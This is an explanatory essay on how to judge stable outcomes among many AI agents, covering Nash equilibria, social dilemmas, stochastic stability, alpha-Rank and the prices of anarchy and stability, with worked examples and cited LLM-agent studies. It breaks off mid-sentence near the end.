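# How to judge stable outcomes among many AI agents: persistence, welfare and inequality

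## What an equilibrium among AI agents is, and what it does not tell us

An equilibrium among AI agents is a combination of behaviours in which no agent would gain by changing only its own behaviour. An agent here is any program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If a shopper uses a program to haggle over the price of a flight, the program is the agent and the shopper is the principal. An agent's payoff is a number that measures how well it achieved its assigned goal, such as money saved, profit made or points scored in a simulated game. That goal might not capture what the principal cares about.

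Researchers study several kinds of AI agents in groups. Some learn by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, in which they act, collect rewards, and come to repeat the actions that brought more reward. Others are LLM agents, in which a large language model picks the actions. Researchers have put LLM agents into games, simulated communities and artificial markets, and these agents also post and vote on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The money at stake is most obvious with pricing software, which adjusts a seller's prices as demand and rivals' prices change.

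It is debatable whether any of these groups is a society. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set four requirements: separate objectives for each agent, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population in sustained contact. In their view, no existing system fully meets all four. A planner, a coder and a reviewer working on one piece of software don't qualify because they serve a single goal, and trading algorithms that execute fixed strategies form, at most, a society of the firms that run them. The concept of an equilibrium, by contrast, needs only two agents with separate payoffs.

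Two agents are also enough to raise the question of what success means. For a lone agent, the measure of success is its reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, matches the concepts of game theory to those of reinforcement learning one by one, and with only one agent they reduce to the problem of a single learner maximising its reward. With a second agent that has its own goal, there are two rewards and no rule for combining them. Neither agent's reward settles whether an outcome of 9 and 1 is better than one of 4 and 4. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) goes further, stating that no single number can adequately track such a group.

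Checking that each agent is well made also does not show that the overall outcome is good. Tennenholtz and Madmon's *Artificial Social Intelligence* describes a loan market in which every lender's software meets a standard fairness test, so that creditworthy applicants from two groups have the same chance of approval from any given lender. The market as a whole can still treat the groups differently. If the lenders' mistakes coincide more often for one group, a wrongly rejected applicant from that group is less likely to be approved by another lender than a wrongly rejected applicant from the other group.

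### Nash equilibrium

A strategy specifies what an agent will do in each situation it might meet. It can include chance, as when an inspector audits at random, and game theorists then call it a mixed strategy. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to all the others. He proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

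*The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes an "announcement test" for equilibrium: if all players revealed their strategies at the same time, none would want to change theirs. The paper also explains why economists find the concept useful. Advice that forms an equilibrium remains good for each player when the others follow theirs. Players who keep adjusting to one another may settle at an equilibrium, so it can serve as a prediction. An agreement that is an equilibrium needs no outside enforcer. These uses all concern whether players will change their strategies, and the definition of an equilibrium does not include how well they fare.

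Knowing that two agents have reached an equilibrium does not tell us whether another equilibrium would be better for them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), two players each choose A or B (the labels are changed here). If both choose A, each gets 2; otherwise each gets 1. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing B, because a player who switches alone still gets 1. Moving from the B equilibrium to the A equilibrium is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

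### Four agents and a public good

In that game the better outcome was at least an equilibrium too. Often it isn't. Take four agents, each holding one unit. To cooperate is to pay the unit into a common pot, and to defect is to keep it. The pot doubles, and all four agents share it equally, defectors included. If c agents cooperate, each agent receives 2c/4, and a defector has its own unit on top:

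payoff = (c × 2 / 4), plus 1 for a defector

| Cooperators among the other three | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Defecting yields 0.5 more in every row because a contributor gives up 1 unit, which is doubled in the pot, and gets back only a quarter of the result, or 0.5. If all four agents cooperate, each gets 2, but any one of them could get 2.5 by defecting alone. If all four defect, each gets 1, and an agent that cooperated alone would get 0.5. Universal defection is therefore the only equilibrium in a single round.

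Universal defection is also the worst outcome for the group. The four payoffs sum to 4 plus the number of cooperators, so the total runs from 4 when everyone defects to 8 when everyone cooperates. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 0.5, and each of the other three loses 0.5. Moving from universal defection to universal cooperation would be a Pareto improvement that doubles every payoff, but no agent can bring it about alone. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse when everyone acts selfishly than when everyone cooperates.

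*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this same game to test strategies that language models wrote. It reports welfare efficiency, which is the total rescaled so that 0 is the worst the game allows and 1 is the best. Universal defection yields half of the attainable total but has a welfare efficiency of 0, so a reader who confuses the two measures will misjudge how bad the outcome is.

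The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players and grew out of an experiment that the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran in January 1950. They wanted to show that Nash's equilibrium need not predict what people do, and it often doesn't. Holt and Roth report that players managed at least some cooperation in countless later experiments. Even then, the equilibrium shows where cooperation will be hard to maintain.

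### Three meanings of "stable"

Calling an outcome stable can mean several things. Ecologists have argued about stability since the 1950s, and *Stability in plant–pollinator communities across organizational levels* lists at least four properties that go by that name. Three meanings matter most for AI agents. An outcome is strategically stable, in Nash's sense, if no agent gains by deviating alone. A pattern is dynamically stable if the population tends to return to it after a small disturbance. Persistence is how long a pattern, a shared resource or a population of agents lasts.

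Universal defection in the public goods game is stable in all three senses. An agent that cooperates alone earns less than it would by defecting. If a few agents started cooperating, they would earn less than the defectors, so a population whose agents copy the more successful ones would return to defection. The game uses up no resources, so defection can continue indefinitely. An outcome can therefore be stable in all three senses and still have the lowest possible welfare. Other outcomes can have some of these three properties without the rest.

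In some versions of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is strategically stable but not dynamically stable. Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015), in *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 360 students play it in groups of twelve for 100 rounds. A loss was worth 0 points, a tie 1, and a win 1.1, 2 or 4 depending on the group. Choosing each move a third of the time is an equilibrium whatever a win is worth. Suppose a few players drift towards rock. They score as well as before against players who randomise. When they play rock against one another, they tie and get 1 point each, whereas a randomiser who meets rock averages 0.7 points if a win is worth 1.1 and about 1.67 if a win is worth 4. The drift therefore grows when a win is worth 1.1, because the drifters outscore the randomisers, and dies away when a win is worth 4.

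The students behaved accordingly. Hoffman and colleagues counted how many of the twelve would have to switch to restore an even split, and calculated the range of averages that equilibrium play would produce 95% of the time. When a win was worth 1.1 points, nine of ten groups exceeded that range. When it was worth 2 or 4, nineteen of twenty groups stayed within the range and the other fell below it. The simulated reinforcement learners in the same work also strayed further when a win was worth 1.1 points than when it was worth 4. Straying did not hurt the group in the 1.1-point games, because a tie gives out 2 points in total and a decided game only 1.1.

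Conversely, a pattern of play can attract learners without being an equilibrium. In one example, three players sit in a ring, and each chooses heads or tails and scores 1 if its choice differs from that of the player on its left. At most two can succeed at once. The third then gains by switching, but this makes the player on its right fail. That player switches in turn, and play cycles through six combinations of choices. None of the six is an equilibrium, because one player can always gain by switching, but no such switch leads out of the loop. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that such a loop attracts learners under two standard models of learning, whatever the exact sizes of the payoffs. They trace games of this shape to work by Jordan in 1993.

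The players' total score is also higher on the loop. In the only equilibrium, all three players toss fair coins and their total averages 1.5 a round, while on the loop it is always 2. The gap can grow without limit if heads against a left-hand neighbour's tails scores M instead of 1. Each combination on the loop then totals M + 1, but the equilibrium total stays below 3 however large M becomes, because the players shift towards heads until scores of M are rare. Ligett and Piliouras (2011) describe this sort of result, in which simple learners end up with the best possible total, arbitrarily far above the best equilibrium. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* uses such a game to argue that equilibria can give a qualitatively wrong picture of what selfish agents achieve.

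*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) shows that a broad class of learning rules cannot always lead to an equilibrium. These rules compute the next strategies from the current ones alone, without chance or memory. In some games, every such rule has starting points from which play never settles at an equilibrium. For some games, such rules can fail to reach even a near-equilibrium. The proof does not cover rules that use chance, and some of those do get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. A claim that agents will eventually reach an equilibrium therefore needs evidence about the particular agents and game.

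Persistence and strategic stability do not always go together in a common-pool resource, a shared stock that regrows but can run out. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, four agents share a stock of 16 for twenty rounds. A restrained agent takes an eighth of the stock each round and a greedy one takes a quarter. Four restrained agents leave half the stock, which grows back in full, while four greedy agents empty it in the first round and nothing grows again.

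Greed by every agent in every round is nonetheless an equilibrium, even though it exhausts the resource in the first round. Each agent gets 4 in that round and nothing afterwards. An agent that held back alone would get 2, leaving a stock of 2 that regrows to 5.5. The most it could then get is a quarter of that stock, for a total of 3.375, which is less than 4. If all four had held back for nineteen rounds and grabbed only in the last, each would have got 42.

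### Degenerate and exploitative outcomes

The emptied stock is a clear case of a degenerate outcome, a lasting pattern that yields little of value to anyone. For nineteen rounds the agents keep playing best replies to one another, though the stock is empty. Judging a payoff to be "little" requires a standard. Payoffs of 4 where 42 was possible will strike most people as degenerate. Universal defection in the public goods game, which yields 1 where 2 was possible, is a less clear case, and the judgment may depend on whether 1 is enough to live on.

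An exploitative outcome is a lasting pattern in which some gain by keeping others below what a feasible alternative would give them. It can occur without any waste, so anyone who looks only for waste will miss it. Suppose two agents divide 10 units by naming their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each agent gets what it asked for; otherwise both get nothing. A demand of 9 against a demand of 1 is an equilibrium, because either agent would get nothing if it asked for more and would get less if it asked for less. All 10 units are used, and no Pareto improvement exists, because any gain for the weaker agent would leave the stronger one with less.

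The people harmed by an equilibrium may not be players in the game. If the agents are two pricing programs, for example, shoppers make no moves, and the amount they overpay is not subtracted from either program's payoff. The programs can therefore be in equilibrium and earn a high combined payoff at the shoppers' expense.

Taken literally, the phrase "a feasible alternative" makes the definition of exploitation too broad. Even an equal split of the 10 units would count as exploitative, since each agent would get more under some other split. Anyone who calls an arrangement exploitative therefore has to name a specific alternative and defend it as the right comparison, because the payoffs and the equilibrium don't determine which alternative to use.

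## The case for stability as the test of success

The strongest reason to judge a society of agents by its stability is that a planner cannot rely on an outcome that agents will abandon. This holds even though stable outcomes can be bad. Suppose the four agents in the public goods game play once, and each pursues only its own payoff. A planner who counts on the 8 units that universal cooperation would produce will end up with 4. Universal cooperation would be better, but the planner cannot get it without changing the agents or the rules.

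Stability also helps people plan. Whoever runs a marketplace for AI agents has to set fees, build capacity and write rules before most of the trading happens. The operator can prepare for the agents' behavior if it settles at an equilibrium that can be calculated beforehand. If their behavior keeps changing, a measurement of their welfare may be out of date before anyone acts on it.

Another argument for stability is that collapse ends all later benefit. An arrangement that yields 10 a round and collapses after three rounds produces 30 in total, while one that yields 2 a round for a hundred rounds produces 200. Some simulations of shared resources use survival time as a main score for this reason. But this argument supports persistence, not strategic stability, because a strategically stable arrangement can still collapse, as the greedy equilibrium in the shared-stock game did. It also makes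 persistence valuable only as a means to further benefits, so an arrangement that yields nothing is no better for lasting another hundred rounds.

### Designing the equilibrium

The argument from planning is most convincing when someone calculates an equilibrium and then changes it. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) models a population of language models that run social media accounts. Each account chooses how much weight to give the opinions of different groups of people. An account benefits from speaking for large groups, because they bring attention, but does worse if it contradicts itself by mixing groups with conflicting opinions or if it resembles the other accounts. The platform influences how much each of these factors counts, for example by how it ranks posts.

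Suppose a platform has two accounts, 80% of the audience belongs to one group and 20% to another, and there are no conflicts of opinion. An account gets 0.8 for speaking for the majority or 0.2 for speaking for the minority, minus a penalty if both accounts speak for the same group. With a penalty of 0.5, two accounts that both speak for the majority get 0.3 each. Either would get only 0.2 by switching to the minority, so neither switches, and nobody speaks for the minority. If the platform raises the penalty to 0.7, they get 0.1 each, so either would gain by switching. The higher penalty removes the equilibrium in which everyone ignores the minority, without the platform ordering any account to switch.

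For the full model, Wang and colleagues derive a formula for the equilibrium in which every account gives every group some weight. They then calculate those weights across a grid of platform settings, and count a group as excluded if its weight falls below 5%. On data about five personality groups, exclusion occurred in about 4.5% of the grid for a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and in 0.5% for its non-reasoning counterpart. People high in neuroticism were the largest group, but a strong penalty on inconsistency still pushed their weight towards zero. In an example with another model, a stronger incentive for diversity removed most of the exclusion.

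These are calculations from an assumed payoff formula, and the language models did not choose the weights. The equilibrium is a good prediction only if real accounts pursue roughly the goals assumed in the formula. Wang and colleagues judged exclusion to be bad independently of the calculation, and used the equilibrium to find settings that avoid it.

### Where a noisy population spends its time

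Many games have more than one equilibrium, so a planner needs a way to predict which one the agents will reach. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. The table gives one hunter's payoff.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that both players get more there than in the hare equilibrium. But a hunter whose partner hunts stag with probability p gets 4p on average from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 3/4. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this means that a player loses more by deviating alone from it than from the stag equilibrium. A hunter who switches to stag while the other keeps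 hunting hare loses 3, and one who switches to hare while the other keeps hunting stag loses 1.

In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) added random errors to a population of this kind and asked where it would end up. Young (1993) did the same in *The Evolution of Conventions* for players who know only part of what others did in the past.

1. At each step, a random agent reconsiders its choice. It picks stag if more than fifteen of the twenty currently hunt stag, hare if fewer than fifteen do, and tosses a coin at exactly fifteen.
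2. With a small probability, it makes an error and picks the other option.
3. Errors can carry the population out of either equilibrium. Over a long enough time, the share of time it spends in each state therefore approaches a fixed value, wherever it started.
4. Now let errors become rarer and rarer. A state is stochastically stable if its share of the time does not shrink to zero.

Five errors in close succession can cut the number of stag hunters from twenty to fifteen, at which point the whole population may switch to hare. Switching from hare to stag takes fifteen errors. If agents err one time in ten, the population spends about 3.5 billion times as long with everyone hunting hare as with everyone hunting stag, and rarer errors make the imbalance larger. Hare therefore ranks first by persistence, although stag has the higher payoff. This is the simplest case in which persistence and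 welfare disagree, and it involves no exploitation or conflict over who gets what.

Mailath and colleagues proved that a large, noisy population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium in every symmetric two-choice game with two strict equilibria of this sort. (An equilibrium is strict if anyone who deviates alone does worse.) They note that the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the higher-paying one if both choices have the same worst payoff. For example, if hare paid 3 only when the other hunter also chose hare, and 0 otherwise, stag would be the better choice once more than 3/7 of the population hunted it. The population would then spend nearly all its time hunting stag.

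The long run can be extremely long, though. If 200 agents start at stag and each errs one time in a hundred, fifty of them would have to err at once to reach the tipping point, and the chance of that at any given moment is below one in 10<sup>50</sup>. They would keep hunting stag for as long as anyone ran the system. The result also depends on errors being equally likely in every state. If the twenty agents erred one time in ten near hare, perhaps because poor results led them to experiment, but one time in 10,000 near stag, they would spend most of their time at stag.

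A designer may also be able to change the winner through the agents' attitude to risk. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average payoff with

value = (1/β) × log(average of e<sup>β × payoff</sup>)

A positive β gives extra weight to good luck and a negative β to bad luck. As β approaches 0, the value approaches the ordinary average. For the stag hunt above, their formula puts the tipping point at (e<sup>3β</sup> − 1)/(e<sup>4β</sup> − 1), which is 75% for agents who care only about the average and 36% at β = 1. Stag becomes the long-run winner once the tipping point falls below one half, when β exceeds about 0.61.

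*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a similar pattern among reinforcement learners in a stag hunt. The most risk-averse agents settled on hunting hare, with a team return near 20, while the less risk-averse ones settled on stag, with a return near 60. When a partner began to make errors, the hare hunters kept most of their return and the stag hunters lost a large part of theirs. But even if a stag team lost half its return, it would still have about 30, more than the hare team had before the errors.

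It is unclear whether LLM agents behave like these noisy learners. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of LLM agents in a stag hunt, cautions that the long-run theories do not establish how such agents form beliefs. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play a version in which the hunt fails unless all ten join. This makes stag far riskier. With payoffs of 4 for a successful hunt and 3 for hare, an agent would need to be about 97% sure that each of the other nine will join, if they decide independently. The copies settled on stag anyway, almost regardless of how much they could see of one another's past choices. The games lasted only twenty rounds, so the result doesn't refute a claim about the long run, but a planner may care more about those early rounds.

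### Alpha-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) ranks AI systems by the share of time each is played in the long run. It does not use Nash equilibria because they are hard to compute in general, a game can have many, and learning agents may never reach any of them.

The strategies in alpha-Rank can be whole programs, such as different versions of the Go program AlphaGo. Each role in the game has its own population, whose members all start with the same strategy. Occasionally one member switches to another strategy at random. Members then tend to copy whoever scores better, until the new strategy has either taken over or died out. In Omidshafiei and colleagues' example, each population has fifty members and the copying strength, α, is 0.1. A new strategy then has a 2% chance of taking over if it scores the same as the old one, a 9.6% chance if it scores a point more,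 and a 0.07% chance if it scores a point less. The method uses these chances to compute the share of time the populations spend at each combination of strategies in the long run, and ranks the combinations by that share.

In rock-paper-scissors, Alpha-Rank gives each choice a third of the time, which is sensible because no move is best. In the stag hunt above, the same settings have both populations hunting hare more than 99.99% of the time, because a player who switches alone from hare to stag loses 3, while one who switches alone from stag to hare loses only 1. Alpha-Rank therefore ranks hare first, although two players earn more when both hunt stag.

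Omidshafiei and colleagues present the ranking as a measure of evolutionary strength, and there is nothing wrong with using it that way. But readers could mistake it for a ranking of how well a society of such agents would do. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies the method to joint policies, which are complete plans for all the players at once. That mistake is easier to make here because a ranking of joint policies looks a lot like a ranking of outcomes.

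### Repeated play and the folk theorem

Agents that expect to meet again can reward and punish one another, which greatly enlarges the set of equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if a repeated game has no known last round and the players are patient enough, it has an equilibrium for every feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

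In the public goods game, an agent can always get 1 by keeping its unit. Suppose all four agents contribute in every round, and any defection leads everyone to defect from then on. A defector gains 0.5 in that round but then gets 1 instead of 2 in each later round. Contributing is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one in three.

The same threat can sustain a worse arrangement. Suppose three agents contribute in every round and the fourth never does. The contributors get 1.5 each and the free rider gets 2.5. A contributor that stopped would gain 0.5 once and lose 0.5 in every later round, so it keeps contributing if the chance of another round is above one half. Universal defection is also still an equilibrium. The repeated game therefore has equilibria with total payoffs of 8, 7 and 4 per round, and someone who knows only that the agents have reached an equilibrium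 cannot tell which one it is. Agents that trade, bid or post on the same platform will often meet again, so this problem will be common.

The wording of the agents' instructions can change the outcome. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource, with each share proportional to the bid. In a two-agent game where the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent, the one-round equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5, which gives each half the resource and a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but the profit rises to 0.9.

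When the prompt asked for the highest profit in the current round alone, the agents ended up at the equilibrium. When another prompt gave them ten rounds and pointed out that they would all benefit if they all bid lower, they moved close to the highest total payoff. This prompt practically spelled out the strategy, including punishment for a rival that bid high, so the result is poor evidence that agents would cooperate unprompted. With more than two agents, cooperation also required each agent to see the others' individual bids. Still, a planner who had calculated only the one-round equilibrium would have predicted the wrong bids for the ten-round case.

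### Stability as a filter

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, objected to the common practice of defining a learning rule and checking whether it converges to an equilibrium of the one-round game. They did not think such convergence was a well-motivated goal in itself. One of their examples is the following game, with the row player's payoff first.

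| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does. But if the row player always chooses Down, the column player learns to answer with Left, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player learns to answer with Right, and they get 3 and 2. Both do better because the row player gave up its best reply and, in effect, taught the column player to choose Right.

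Shoham and colleagues want researchers to state their purpose first, because each purpose has its own test. A model of how people learn should match what people do. A team of programs with one shared goal should achieve much of that goal with a reasonable use of resources, and equilibrium rarely matters there because the programs are not free to deviate. An agent that serves its own interests should earn a high reward against the opponents it is likely to meet. Equilibrium still matters when the purpose is to compute one, or to find out which learning rules are best replies to each other. Stone (2007) argued in a response, *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, that the field includes problems that game theory cannot usefully frame.

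Defenders of stability can accept nearly all of this, because they don't have to claim that every stable outcome is good. They can first rule out the outcomes that agents would abandon, then use welfare, fairness or some other standard to choose among the rest. Wang and colleagues do something close to this when they look for equilibria that exclude nobody.

I think this is the best version of the view, but it concedes that stability alone is not the test of success.

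How many outcomes the stability test rules out depends on the game. In the one-round public goods game, only universal defection passes, so the other standards cannot change the result. In the repeated game, outcomes with totals from 4 to 8 pass, and the choice among them depends almost entirely on the other standards.

A filter can also remove the wrong outcomes. A filter based on Nash equilibrium would discard the loop in the three-player ring game, although the loop gives the players a higher total payoff than the equilibrium. A filter based on where learners spend their time would keep the loop. In the stag hunt, a filter based on long-run time would discard stag, although 200 agents that rarely err could keep hunting stag for as long as anyone ran them. Whoever applies the filter therefore has to specify how the agents learn, how often they err and how long the society will run.

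## The case for total welfare

Several outcomes can pass a stability filter, and the most direct way to rank them is by total welfare. On this view, a society of agents succeeds to the extent that its members together achieve what was attainable. In the repeated public goods game, universal contribution (total welfare of 8 per round) therefore ranks above one free rider (7) and universal defection (4).

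The usual total is the utilitarian sum, which adds the payoffs of everyone who counts, with equal weight. Any Pareto improvement raises the sum, so when the sum is as high as it can be, no agent can gain without another losing. The sum can also rank outcomes when the agents' interests conflict. For example, the free rider gains less than the other three agents lose in total, so free riding lowers the sum.

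A total of 7 is hard to interpret without knowing which totals the game allows. Welfare efficiency rescales the total so that the worst possible total is 0 and the best is 1. Totals in this game range from 4 to 8, so with one free rider, welfare efficiency is (7 − 4) / (8 − 4), or 0.75. The measure applies to any outcome, stable or not. Researchers who study equilibria more often use a ratio.

### The price of anarchy

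In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed comparing the worst equilibrium with the best outcome that a central planner could impose. They called this comparison the coordination ratio, now known as the price of anarchy. When agents have costs, it is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest attainable cost. When agents have payoffs, researchers instead divide the highest attainable total by the total at the worst equilibrium. In both cases, a ratio of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is as good as the planner's best outcome, and larger ratios are worse.

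The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Drivers travel from a suburb to a train station by one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide one. Everyone therefore takes the narrow road, and the trip lasts an hour. If a planner could send a fraction x of the drivers down the narrow road and the rest down the wide one, the average trip in hours would be

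x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x + x²

The average travel time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. The average at equilibrium is 1 hour, so the price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Compared with the equilibrium, an even split would save half the drivers thirty minutes and leave the other half no worse off. But the split is not itself an equilibrium, because any driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching.

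A related example from Dietrich Braess in 1968 shows why a planner should look at total welfare even when every outcome is stable. Drivers have two routes, each with one wide road and one narrow road like Pigou's. They split evenly, and the trip takes 90 minutes. The planner then builds a very fast link between the midpoints of the two routes. All the drivers use it to take both narrow roads, and the trip takes two hours. Traffic is in equilibrium before and after, so a planner who checked only for stability would see nothing wrong with the new link.

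The price of anarchy also works with standards other than the sum. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou measured the expected load on the busiest link of a network. In their simplest case, two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, and each tosses a coin to choose. This is an equilibrium, but the agents pick the same link half the time, so the expected load is 1.5, while a planner could have kept it at 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that the ratio on two identical links never exceeds 3/2 for any number of agents.

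Such a bound applies to every equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) gives a bound of e/(e − 1), about 1.58, for auctions in which each bidder scales its bids by a factor it chooses. Every equilibrium without randomisation therefore achieves at least 63% of the best total. Other games have no such bound. *Cities at Play* (2026) reports a ratio of (1 + δ)/2δ in a model of people choosing where to live, where δ is a payoff parameter that can be arbitrarily small, and the ratio is 50.5 when δ = 0.01.

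Readers of papers on LLM agents need to check how each paper defines the price of anarchy, because the ratio may be inverted. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) had 225 LLM agents choose among nine city blocks. Each block holds fifty agents, and its residents are best off when it is half full, so total welfare is highest with 25 agents in each. Li and colleagues define the price of anarchy as the final total divided by the optimal one, which makes 1 the best score and lower numbers worse. A score of 0.8 on their scale would be 1.25 on the usual one. Their final state is the point at which 90% of the agents have stayed put for three steps, which need not be the worst equilibrium, or an equilibrium at all.

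### The price of stability

The worst equilibrium matters most to someone who cannot influence which one the agents reach, but an operator who can recommend an outcome will care more about the best one. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues use the term "price of stability" for the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest attainable cost. In their games, agents choose network links, and those who use a link split its cost equally.

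Suppose ten agents need the same connection and can use a link that costs 1 or a link that costs 10. If all ten split the cost of the expensive link equally, each pays 1. An agent that moved to the cheap link alone would also pay 1, so nobody gains by moving. This is the worst equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 10. All ten using the cheap link is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

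Sometimes even the best equilibrium is wasteful. Suppose four agents can share a link that costs 1.01 or use private links that cost 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, respectively. If they split the shared link equally, each pays 0.2525, so the agent with the cheapest private link leaves and pays 0.25. The other three would then pay 0.337 each, so the next agent leaves for its own link at 0.333. The last two leave for the same reason. This is the only equilibrium, and in it the four agents pay 2.08 in total for a connection that could have cost 1.01.

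Anshelevich and colleagues prove that with k agents, the price of stability is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For a hundred agents, this bound is about 5.2, while the price of anarchy can reach 100. Their proof gives each link a score equal to its cost multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x, where x is the number of users.

1. When an agent switches links to save money, the total score falls by exactly the amount it saves.
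2. Agents that start from the cheapest network and keep making such switches must therefore stop at an equilibrium, and its score is no higher than the score they started with.
3. The starting score is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the cost of the cheapest network, and no network costs more than its score.

The proof doubles as advice to an operator, who can start the agents at the optimum and let them adjust.

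Comparing the price of anarchy with the price of stability shows what kind of help the agents need. The price of anarchy is 2 in both the one-round and the repeated public goods game, because universal defection is an equilibrium in each. The price of stability is also 2 in the one-round game, but it is 1 in the repeated game if the agents are likely enough to meet again. An operator of the repeated game may then only have to recommend a better equilibrium, while an operator of the one-round game has to change the rules or the agents.

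### Totals away from equilibrium

Both prices describe equilibria, but real agents may not be at one. Imagine two identical roads that each take x⁴ hours when a fraction x of the drivers use them. The only equilibrium is an even split, which gets everyone there in under four minutes. This is also the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1, its best possible value. But if every driver takes whichever road was empty the day before, they all end up on the same road every day and the trip takes an hour, sixteen times as long. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that standard learning rules can produce this kind of waste when agents adjust too sharply. It also shows that the price of anarchy can overstate the waste, because learning agents move away from the worst equilibria in some textbook games.

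Groups of LLM agents can waste capacity in a similar way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had sixteen agents each send one job to either of two servers. Server A was down for two rounds and then recovered, but the status report ran two rounds late and still listed it as unavailable. In the main test, nine agents had unfinished jobs and one round left. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. Every agent saw a record of a successful request to A, which proved that it was working again.

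If m agents choose A and b choose B, they complete min(m, 6) + min(b, 2) jobs. Seven agents choosing A and two choosing B would complete eight, the most possible. But the agents saw identical prompts and could not communicate, so a fairer benchmark assumes that each chooses A independently with the same probability. The best probability is about 0.74, which yields 7.40 jobs on average.

None of the five models reached that benchmark. GPT-6 Luna completed 6.04 jobs on average, and Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 6.00, because nearly all their valid requests went to A while B stood idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many requests to B and completed 4.88. Sharing the record sometimes helped, raising Sol's total from 2.12 to 6.00.

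Selfishness does not explain the loss, because any agent could have done better for itself by switching. When all nine agents choose A, each has a 6/9 chance of success, but any one of them could have made its own success certain by choosing B. Seven agents at A and two at B would be an equilibrium that wastes nothing. Even in the equilibrium where all nine randomise with the same probabilities, they would complete 7.29 jobs on average. The agents did not know that nine of them remained, but Haiku still chose A every time when it was told.

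Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's prompt without explaining its purpose. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each agent got a different one.

| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
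| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent 74% of its requests to A when the agents in a group shared a number and 73% when they had different ones. Examining its decisions one at a time would have revealed almost no difference, yet the groups with different numbers completed two more jobs on average. This is good evidence for measuring the total directly. The total also shows that uniform behaviour is not a fault in itself, since Haiku's agents lost nothing when they again all chose A with only six jobs left.

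### Tolerating a small temptation

A planner who cares about total welfare may accept a slightly unstable outcome to increase it. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) work out how large that increase can be in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*. In their model, a coordinator follows a plan to pick a combination of actions, perhaps at random, and tells each agent its part. The plan's exploitability is the most that any one agent would gain on average by ignoring the coordinator and always taking the same action. The exploitability-welfare frontier gives the highest total welfare attainable at each level of exploitability.

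Their main case is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for one player:

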